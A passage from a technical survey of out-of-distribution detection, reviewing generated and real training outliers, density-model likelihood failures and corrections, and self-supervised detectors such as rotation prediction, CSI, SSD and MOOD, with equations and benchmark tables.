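$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{(a)}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{(b)}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p_G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]}_{\text{(c)}}$$

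Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $p_G$ for the distribution of generated images.

- **Term (a)** is the ordinary classification loss and affects only the classifier.
- **Term (b)** affects both the classifier and the generator. The classifier reduces it by making more uniform predictions on generated images. The generator reduces it by producing images that the classifier can't assign to a class, which moves them away from the ID data.
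- **Term (c)** is the standard GAN loss. It pulls the generated images back towards the ID data.

Together, (b) and (c) should keep the generated images near the edge. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier. The discriminator and generator are not used after training.

The table gives the FPR95 of the MSP for VGG networks trained in the three ways. (These figures are again converted from the share of outliers caught.)

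| ID data | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers | GAN-made outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86% | 0% (used in training) | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86% | 90% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86% | 90% | 61% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 53% | 0% (used in training) | 10% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51% | 0% | 1% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 54% | 0% | 1% |

GAN-made outliers helped in every row without reducing classification accuracy, but with CIFAR-10 the detector still missed most outliers. Lee and colleagues also used real outliers for tuning. For each outlier dataset, they used 1,000 of its images to choose $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size from 126 combinations. This makes the method a supervised detector in this report's sense, even though the GAN learned only from ID images.

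### Gaps around the edge

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubted that this method's GAN would find the whole edge of the data, and that uncertainty at the edge would spread outwards.

Their first argument builds on Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks are almost always confident far from the data. The only exception is when the fastest-growing logits tie exactly, and nothing in the confidence loss produces such a tie. With an extra "none of these" class, high confidence far from the data is acceptable as long as that class's logit grows fastest. Vernekar and colleagues present this as an intuition and say they can't guarantee that training will achieve it.

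They tested it on two round clusters of points in a plane. When the training outliers were placed closely around the clusters, the classifier trained with the confidence loss made highly confident predictions for many distant points, while the one with an extra class labelled them as outliers. Both methods worked when the training outliers were spread over the whole test area. The confident regions lay within a bounded square, so the problem can occur even when inputs are bounded.

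The second problem was that the generator didn't fully surround the data. Lee and colleagues had published a picture of generated points surrounding their data, but they made it with a classifier that had already trained on outliers from the surrounding area. Without that earlier training, the generator in Vernekar and colleagues' experiment produced points near the data that covered only parts of the edge, even after much tuning, and were too alike to improve detection much. If a GAN can't surround two clusters on a plane, it is unlikely to surround CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 pixel values.

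This leaves a disagreement about the extra class, which Lee and colleagues had found worse than uniform predictions. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers may have caused that result, but the comparison used SVHN images. A similar explanation could still hold, since SVHN's house numbers don't surround CIFAR-10 either, and an extra class needs outliers on all sides of the training data.

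Later that year, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), the team tried to cover the edge more systematically. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code produce the directions in which training images normally vary. For the first kind of outlier, they moved a training image $x$ in a direction $v$ at right angles to all of these:

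$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the step. For the second kind, they chose unusual codes, at the distance from the average within which 95% of the training data fall, and turned them back into images. They put all of these images into an extra class.

The experiments used only small greyscale images. With Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as outliers, the new method had an FPR95 of 4%, compared with 87% for the GAN method. With the digits 0 to 4 as ID data and 5 to 9 as outliers, it did slightly worse than the GAN method (23% against 22%) and worse than plain MSP (18%). On the equivalent split of Fashion-MNIST, the new method had an FPR95 of 20% and the GAN method 56%.

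Covering every direction would also take a lot of computation. A digit image has 784 pixels and its code had 8 numbers, which leaves 776 directions at right angles to the data manifold. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few outliers per training image were enough for these datasets, and left colour photographs for future work. Researchers have since generated outliers as feature vectors or with diffusion models.

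### Generated sentences

Zheng and colleagues adapted the GAN approach to dialogue systems, where the outliers that are hardest to detect often look like supported requests. Their example is "Turn on the Bluetooth please", said to a phone without Bluetooth. A classifier may confidently accept this request because many supported requests begin with "Turn on".

Because words are discrete, a generator can't easily adjust a sentence by small amounts, as it can an image. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder that converts sentences into numerical codes and back. The generator produces new codes, and a discriminator compares them with the codes of real requests. A separate classifier processes the decoded sentences, and the generator learns to make that classifier's predictions as uniform as possible. During this training, the classifier receives a weighted average of possible words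 at each position instead of a single word, so small changes in the code still measurably affect its predictions. The generated sentences should resemble supported requests but have no clear intent. The actual intent classifier then trains on them with a term that rewards high entropy, which peaks when the prediction is uniform.

The tests used CLINC150 and Chinese requests to Samsung's assistant, Bixby. For Bixby, one set of outliers contained real requests whose intents the team had removed from training, and another contained chitchat and nonsense. The figures are AUROCs.

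| Training of the intent classifier | CLINC150 | Bixby, removed intents | Bixby, chitchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers (MSP) | 92.9% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Requests with random words replaced | 94.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Generated sentences | 95.4% | 73.8% | 98.5% |
| Generated sentences, with unlabelled requests for the autoencoder and discriminator | 95.8% | 75.9% | 98.6% |
| Unlabelled requests treated as outliers | 93.5% | 33.7% | 92.8% |

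The generated sentences helped most with chitchat and least with removed intents, although the method was meant for outliers that resemble supported requests. Replacing random words, which is much simpler, gave most of the improvement on chitchat. The bottom row shows the danger of training on unchecked data. For Bixby, the unlabelled requests came from user logs, and the assistant could probably handle most of them. Training the classifier to be unsure about these requests pushed the AUROC on removed intents well below chance.

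### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues took a simpler route in 2018. Instead of generating outliers near the data, they used a large and varied collection of real ones. Their method, Outlier Exposure, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\text{OE}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

where $p_{\text{OE}}$ is the distribution of the collected outliers and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. That term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It equals the KL divergence in Lee and colleagues' loss plus the constant $\log K$, so the two have exactly the same effect on training. What changed was where the outliers came from and how the researchers tested the result.

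For CIFAR and SVHN, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a classifier in the usual way and then fine-tuned it with outliers for a few passes through the ID data. They chose $\lambda$ using noise and distorted ID images, such as pictures cut into 16 pieces that were then shuffled. They did not use the final test's outliers in training or tuning, and they tested a single network on all of them.

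The table shows averages over eight or nine kinds of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues reverse the usual meaning of FPR95, so here it is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| ID data | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
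| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The method also worked on text, where using Wikipedia sentences as training outliers raised a newsgroup classifier's average AUROC from 83% to 98%. It also transferred further than the extra-class experiments would suggest. An SVHN classifier trained with only natural images as outliers got better at detecting emojis.

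These averages somewhat overstate the improvement on real pictures, because they include artificial images. For CIFAR-100, three of the eight test sets were random noise or computer-drawn blobs, and their average FPR95 fell from 50% to 14%. The average for the five sets of real pictures fell from 70% to 53%.

The results were also uneven when the outliers were close to the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. With the two datasets swapped, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a classifier of 365 scene categories tested on 69 new ones, it rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%, despite fine-tuning on a collection as varied as ImageNet-22K.

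Hendrycks and colleagues removed from Tiny Images every picture that appears in CIFAR, but they don't describe removing other pictures of the same classes. The training outliers may therefore have included some cats and trucks, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should recognise, and this would make the task harder. They may also have included objects similar to those in the CIFAR-100 test, which would make the task easier because the test outliers would not be entirely unseen.

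### Real outliers against generated ones

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared their collection with Lee and colleagues' GAN. They used the published code with its default settings and again tested one network on every kind of outlier. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 (in the reversed sense) was 32.3% with ordinary training and 37.3% with the GAN. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on real outliers cut the rate to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset, and fine-tuning on real outliers added another eight or nine.

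Lee and colleagues reported much better results for the GAN, but they had tuned it separately for each kind of outlier. The two experiments also used different networks and test sets, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. The test with a single network is still closer to real use.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the extra class. Outlier Exposure improved it, but it still performed worse than uniform predictions. Vernekar and colleagues accept that their argument for the extra class applies mainly when the training outliers lie close to the data. If the outliers cover the input space broadly, their theory gives no reason to prefer either method. Later work kept the collected outliers but replaced the MSP with an energy score, which uses all the logits.

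### How many outliers, and which ones

Outlier Exposure needs variety more than quantity. The experiments often used only about 1% of Tiny Images, and limiting the collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference. But using the CIFAR-10 training set, which also has 50,000 images, as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes beyond that made little difference.

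The outliers also need to be realistic. Adding noise to ID photographs didn't work, because the network quickly learned to spot the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. For text, Wikipedia sentences were less useful until the researchers processed them to look more like the ID data, since the network could otherwise rely on superficial differences. Giving harder outliers more weight improved detection of the most difficult anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise.

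Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, pushed the number of outliers much lower. They studied anomaly detection, in which one class of images is normal and every other class in the dataset is anomalous. An ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the normal class from just 256 random natural images beat the best previous methods on ImageNet. With a single well-chosen outlier, the AUROC was still 79.3%. (The "zero" in their full title refers to a large pretrained model that needed no training images at all.)

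This was surprising because a binary classifier only has to draw a boundary between two groups, and nothing makes it enclose the normal data. Liznerski and colleagues compared it with a method designed to do so. Their "hypersphere classifier" maps an image to a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and treats $e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$ as the probability that it is normal. The loss for each image is

$$\begin{cases}\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is normal}\\[2pt] -\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier}\end{cases}$$

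Training pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away, so the detector accepts only images that fall within a ball around the origin. It did better than the binary classifier when there were fewer than 32 training outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. It also did better on simple images such as handwritten digits, where the binary classifier needed many outliers. On natural images with a reasonable sample of outliers, enclosing the normal data was unnecessary.

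Random web images are much more varied than the training outliers for Shafaei and colleagues' binary detector, which came from one dataset at a time. This may be why that detector failed on new datasets, a finding that seems to conflict with this result. The normal data in Liznerski and colleagues' main test were also unusually simple, with only one class. When they used many classes as normal data and one as the anomaly, the methods needed more outliers. Random natural images did little to help detect unusual textures or defects in manufactured parts. The result with one outlier is hard to apply because a developer would have to know in advance which picture to choose.

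### The effect on accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning with outliers barely affected classification, changing the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but reduced the error rate to 4.26%, and the FPR95 fell further, from 9.5% to 6.2%. The classifier's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. On a mixture of equal numbers of ID and OOD images, with every prediction on an OOD image counted as wrong, the typical gap between the two fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10.

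Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Outlier Exposure, using images from 597 other classes as outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection for most kinds of new class, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. But it made the network less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by over 10% on images with a covariate shift, which showed the same classes but came from other collections or had distortions such as fog or blur.

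Li and colleagues' explanation is that the loss trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs, which can include unfamiliar-looking pictures of familiar things. They also argue that the network still has only ID classes to choose from, so it never learns directly whether an input is OOD. The two studies used different networks and outlier collections, which may be why they disagree about accuracy on ordinary test images. They don't conflict over covariate shift, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under it.

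## 2018–2023: Learning from unlabelled data by likelihood and by self-supervision

Outlier Exposure needs a collection of outliers and, in its usual form, class labels. Many developers have neither, only, for example, thousands of scans from one hospital or photographs of undamaged parts from a factory. Two families of methods learn from such data. Density models estimate how probable each input is. Self-supervised methods train a network on a task whose labels come from the data itself, such as predicting how far an image was rotated, and use the network's outputs or features to score new inputs.

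### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

The density approach fits a generative model of $p(x)$ to the training inputs and rejects any input whose estimated density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994 as a check on neural networks. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models could assign higher density to out-of-distribution images than to images like those they were trained on. Many researchers had expected the models to detect out-of-distribution images, since they could by then produce convincing images.

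The team tested three kinds of model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder gives only an approximate density. Glow is a normalizing flow, which learns a reversible function $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution $p_z$, and the density of the image follows exactly:

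$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Researchers usually report such densities in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave new CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.46 and SVHN's house numbers 2.39. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A second Glow model, trained on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, gave handwritten digits 1.83 and clothes 2.96. The PixelCNN and the autoencoder also assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods.

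Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less. In a one-dimensional version, the training data might have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the outliers the same mean but a variance of 1. The outliers lie closer to the peak of the training density, so on average they get a higher density than the training data.

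For images, the team approximated the difference in average log-likelihood with a second-order expansion around the shared mean $x_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{out}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\big\}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. In a simplified Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, the log-density curves downwards at the mean, and SVHN's smaller variances make the expression positive whatever the model's parameters. The formula also predicts that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did. The argument is approximate and covers only the simplified model. The problem also runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods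 to CIFAR-10 images.

### Correcting for background and complexity

Other teams looked for the properties that explain these densities. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels. A smooth picture, in which each pixel resembles its neighbours, is easy to predict from these correlations, whatever it shows. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood.

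Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar effect in clothing images, where the likelihood had a 0.85 correlation with the share of black pixels. They also found that a model's likelihood for bacterial DNA depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which differs widely between bacteria but is little help in identifying which one a sequence came from.

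Their remedy is to treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and to cancel the background by comparing two models:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\,p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} \approx \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

The first model, $p_\theta$, is trained on the ordinary training data. The background model, $p_{\theta_0}$, is trained on copies of that data with some of the pixels or letters, typically 10% to 20%, replaced at random. These changes destroy objects and genes but leave general statistics roughly unchanged, so nobody has to mark which pixels are background. If both models fit the background equally well, the two background terms cancel.

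| In-distribution data and outliers | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known bacteria, newly discovered bacteria | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The bacteria dataset is the most realistic test. The ID data are ten classes known before 2011, and the outliers are 60 classes discovered after 2016. The ratio ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly, but it did better than an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5% ranked correctly) and the Mahalanobis detector (52.5%). Ren and colleagues chose their settings using outliers from other sources, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so this report counts the method as a supervised detector.

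A wide comparison by Doorenbos and colleagues shows the limits of such corrections. Correcting Glow for image complexity raised its AUROC from 8.8% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the well-known failure case. But when a single CIFAR class was the normal data and the remaining classes were outliers, the correction raised AUROC only from 53.8% to 55.7%, so the detector was still little better than chance at detecting new kinds of object.

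### Typical sets

The same group proposed changing the test instead of the model in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). In a standard Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55. The region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never land there. The *typical set* is the region that holds almost all the samples. House numbers may lie outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, which would explain why the model assigns them high likelihood but never generates one.

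A detector should then reject densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test raises an alarm if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from batches of held-out ID data, so the test needs no outliers.

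With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of 1%. But a detector in front of a classifier usually has to judge inputs one at a time, which is much harder. The test could also fail on large batches. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothes, so the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

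Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is an arbitrary way to separate inliers from outliers. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences contain about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't be the reason to call all heads an outlier.

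They blame errors in the models instead. They assume that a CIFAR-10 photograph is never a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. They concede that nobody can test this assumption. A small error is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million equally likely training images and 10,000 possible outliers, and a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each real image. The model fails as a detector but is still excellent by the usual measures of a generator, since its average log-likelihood falls only from −13.816 to −13.826 and 99% of the images it generates are still correct.

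Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can do better than chance against every possible kind of outlier. A score reduces a whole image to one number, and some other distribution of images will always produce the same spread of scores as the training data.

### When the right density loses to a wrong one

Li and colleagues go further in their 2025 critique and argue that even a correct density answers the wrong question. In their example, ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and outliers come from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. A model that has learned the ID data perfectly gives higher scores to values closer to 0. Write $X$ for a random ID value, $Y$ for a random outlier and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The AUROC is the chance that $X$ lies closer to 0 than $Y$ does:

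$$P(|X|<|Y|) = \Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \big(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\big)^2 \approx 0.86$$

Now take a badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data. It gives higher scores to smaller values, and its AUROC is

$$P(X<Y) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$$

The difference comes from pairs such as an ID value of −1.5 and an outlier of 1. The correct model ranks the outlier higher because it is closer to 0, while the wrong model ranks the pair correctly because −1.5 is further left.

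The wrong model happens to rank inputs in the same order as the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, $\log\big(p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)\big) = 2x-2$, which increases with $x$. But the model only works for outliers on the right. If they came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, its AUROC would be about 8%, while the correct density would still score 86%. The best score therefore depends on where the outliers are, which we can't learn from the ID data alone.

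The same thing happens with real features. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian clusters to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately made the fit worse by gradually replacing the measured covariance with a generic one. Detection of new classes improved at every step.

Zhang and colleagues had produced a similar reversal with images, where a half-trained copy of a flow detected celebrity faces better than the original did (98% against 96%), even though the original had generated the ID data. They conclude instead that such reversals can only happen when outliers could also have come from the training distribution, which they doubt for photographs and house numbers. If they are right, a perfect model would solve the standard tests. Flows give every image some density, though, so in practice the ranking depends on how a model spreads density over images it has never seen. Zhang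 and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, regard the likelihood ratio as the principled method rather than a patch, which fits the Gaussian example. Ren and colleagues' background model is in effect a guess at $p_{\text{out}}$.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, starting from pure noise. They are much better generators than the flows of 2018, so they offer a test of whether better models are enough. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) adds various amounts of noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model, and measures how far each result is from the original. A model trained only on faces, for example, should reconstruct a car badly.

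Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet and scored each image by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The detector did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but failed badly on Textures. The model often removed noise accurately from pictures of textures without having trained on them, so accurate denoising is weak evidence that an image is familiar. Li and colleagues attribute the model's behaviour to a focus on low-level pixel patterns over meaning, a weakness it shares with flows.

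*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) returns to typicality. It runs a flow in reverse, from image to noise, and tests statistically whether the resulting noise looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. This full test can detect irregularities that are missed by checking only the noise's distance from the centre. That simpler check did poorly in the 2019 experiments, where, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images.

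All these methods depend on a choice of which image details matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will typically rate a dog as 100 times more unusual than a cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. They suggest modelling a coarser description of the image that keeps only the differences that matter. Self-supervised detectors are meant to learn such a description.

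### Predicting how an image was transformed

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, start with images of one normal class, such as dogs. They make 72 versions of each image by combining four rotations, an optional mirror flip and nine shifts of position. They then train a network to identify which of the 72 transformations produced a given version, which requires it to learn what an upright, centred dog looks like.

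At test time, the detector applies all 72 transformations $T_i$ to the new image and checks how well the network recognises them. In its simplest form, the score is the average probability of the right answer:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{72} p\big(i \mid T_i(x)\big)$$

An image of a dog should score higher than an image of an unfamiliar object, on which the network should perform poorly. Across ten tests on CIFAR-10, each with one class as normal and the other nine as outliers, the average AUROC was 86.0%. Deep SVDD, an earlier method that trains a network to map normal images close to a single point, averaged 64.8%.

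Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, split the task into separate predictions of rotation and of horizontal and vertical shift. This raised the average to 90.1%. They also added rotation prediction to an ordinary classifier with labels. The network then has two outputs, one for the class and one for the rotation, and minimises

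$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\big(r \mid R_r(x)\big)$$

where $R_r$ rotates the image by $r$, which is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra task. The outlier score combines the uncertainty of the class prediction with the errors in the rotation prediction. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over several kinds of outlier rose from 91.4% to 96.2%.

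The extra task helps because a network can learn to predict class labels while ignoring much of the information in an image. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The training had not required the network to learn the differences between cats and dogs. Predicting which way up a cat is requires more information about heads, legs and posture, and some of that information can help distinguish dogs from cats.

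Rotation prediction fails when the normal images look much the same at every angle. An orange, a patch of carpet or cells under a microscope have no right way up, so the network can't learn the task, and its predictions are as uncertain for normal images as for outliers. It can also fail when the outlier is easy to orient, such as a cracked bottle with its neck still at the top. The version with separate predictions scored 97.8% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Doorenbos and colleagues' comparison, but only 70.8% on defects in manufactured objects and 69.0% on medical images.

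### CSI: rotated copies as different images

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture. The alterations are usually random crops, mirror flips and changes of colour. Let $z$ be the network's output for one version, $z^+$ its output for the other version of the same picture, and $z^-$ its output for any other picture in the batch. With $\text{sim}$ as the cosine of the angle between two outputs, the loss is

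$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{z^-} e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose there is only one other picture and $\tau = 0.5$. If the network finds both comparisons equally similar, the loss is 0.69. If the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other pair 0.1, it falls to 0.18. Training thus draws versions of one picture together and drives different pictures apart.

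This trains the network to ignore whatever the alterations change. For example, a network trained with colour changes learns to treat red and blue versions of the same car picture alike, so it will be poor at detecting an outlier that is odd only in its colour. The choice of alterations therefore determines in advance which outliers the network can detect.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) builds a detector around this choice. It treats a picture rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as different from the original, so rotated copies join the negatives in the loss. A batch of 100 pictures becomes 400, and the network is trained to separate an upright dog from the same dog on its side. A second output predicts the rotation, as in the earlier methods.

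The basic score compares a new image with the training images $x_m$:

$$s(x) = \max_m \text{sim}\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The first factor is high if the image resembles at least one training image. The second is the length of the output vector, which contrastive training tends to make larger for familiar images. CSI computes this score for all four rotations of the input, comparing each with training images rotated the same way. It then adds a measure of how strongly the second output favours the correct rotation.

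With one CIFAR-10 class as normal, the average AUROC was 94.3%. The gain came from treating rotated copies as different from the originals. When the team treated them as versions of the same picture, detection was worse than with no rotation. They suggest that an alteration helps when it produces images unlike the training data, which then serve as nearby outliers. Rotation does this for dogs and cars but not for textures. With textures as the normal data, using rotated copies as negatives made detection worse, and negatives made by adding noise worked better.

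### SSD and MOOD

CSI needs to store features of the training images and process each input four times. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) kept the contrastive training but used a simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance. Without class labels, SSD has no class means to measure from, so it can group the features into clusters first. A single cluster containing all the training data worked best. The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 without labels. In the first column one class is normal, and in the others all ten are.

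| Detector | Other CIFAR-10 classes | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift prediction | 90.1% | 97.8% | 82.3% |
| CSI | 94.3% | 99.8% | 89.2% |
| SSD | 90.0% | 99.6% | 90.6% |

The figures come from different papers and networks, so small differences mean little. Both contrastive detectors clearly did better than rotation and shift prediction against CIFAR-100, whose objects look most like the training classes. All three methods separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, while plain likelihood did much worse than guessing. SSD was far weaker with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, where its AUROC was 69.6%.

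Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced MOOD in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a different pretraining task in which the network predicts the contents of hidden image patches. They argue that a network trained to classify or compare images can rely on shortcuts, such as one distinctive patch, whereas filling in missing parts requires a fuller representation of the object. After pretraining, the network learns to classify images, first from a large general collection and then from the ID data. The outlier score is again the Mahalanobis distance. MOOD improved on the best earlier results by 5.7% with one normal class, 3.0% with several classes and 2.1% with outliers close to the training data.

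Part of that improvement may come from the large image collection rather than from the hidden patches. The collection was the full ImageNet, whose classes include many of the animals and vehicles that later appear as outliers. CSI and SSD were trained on the ID data alone. MOOD's training data included no examples marked as outliers, so it counts as unsupervised in this report's sense, but the data did include pictures of similar things.

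A 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues partly avoids this problem because all the networks used the 1,000-class ImageNet. Some learned it from labels in the usual way, while others started with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The figures are FPR95s for the MSP, so lower is better. ImageNet-OOD contains classes from the larger ImageNet that don't overlap with the 1,000.

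| Network | Outliers | Training with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 70% | 64% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-OOD | 80% | 76% |
| ViT-S/16 | Textures | 67% | 61% |
| ViT-S/16 | iNaturalist | 73% | 73% |

Self-supervision helped in three cases, hurt in two and made no difference in one. Every detector accepted most of the outliers. The MSP may not be the best way to use such features, since SSD and MOOD measure distances instead. However, the results do not suggest that self-supervision alone solves the problem on large, varied datasets.

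### What stays the same in the training data

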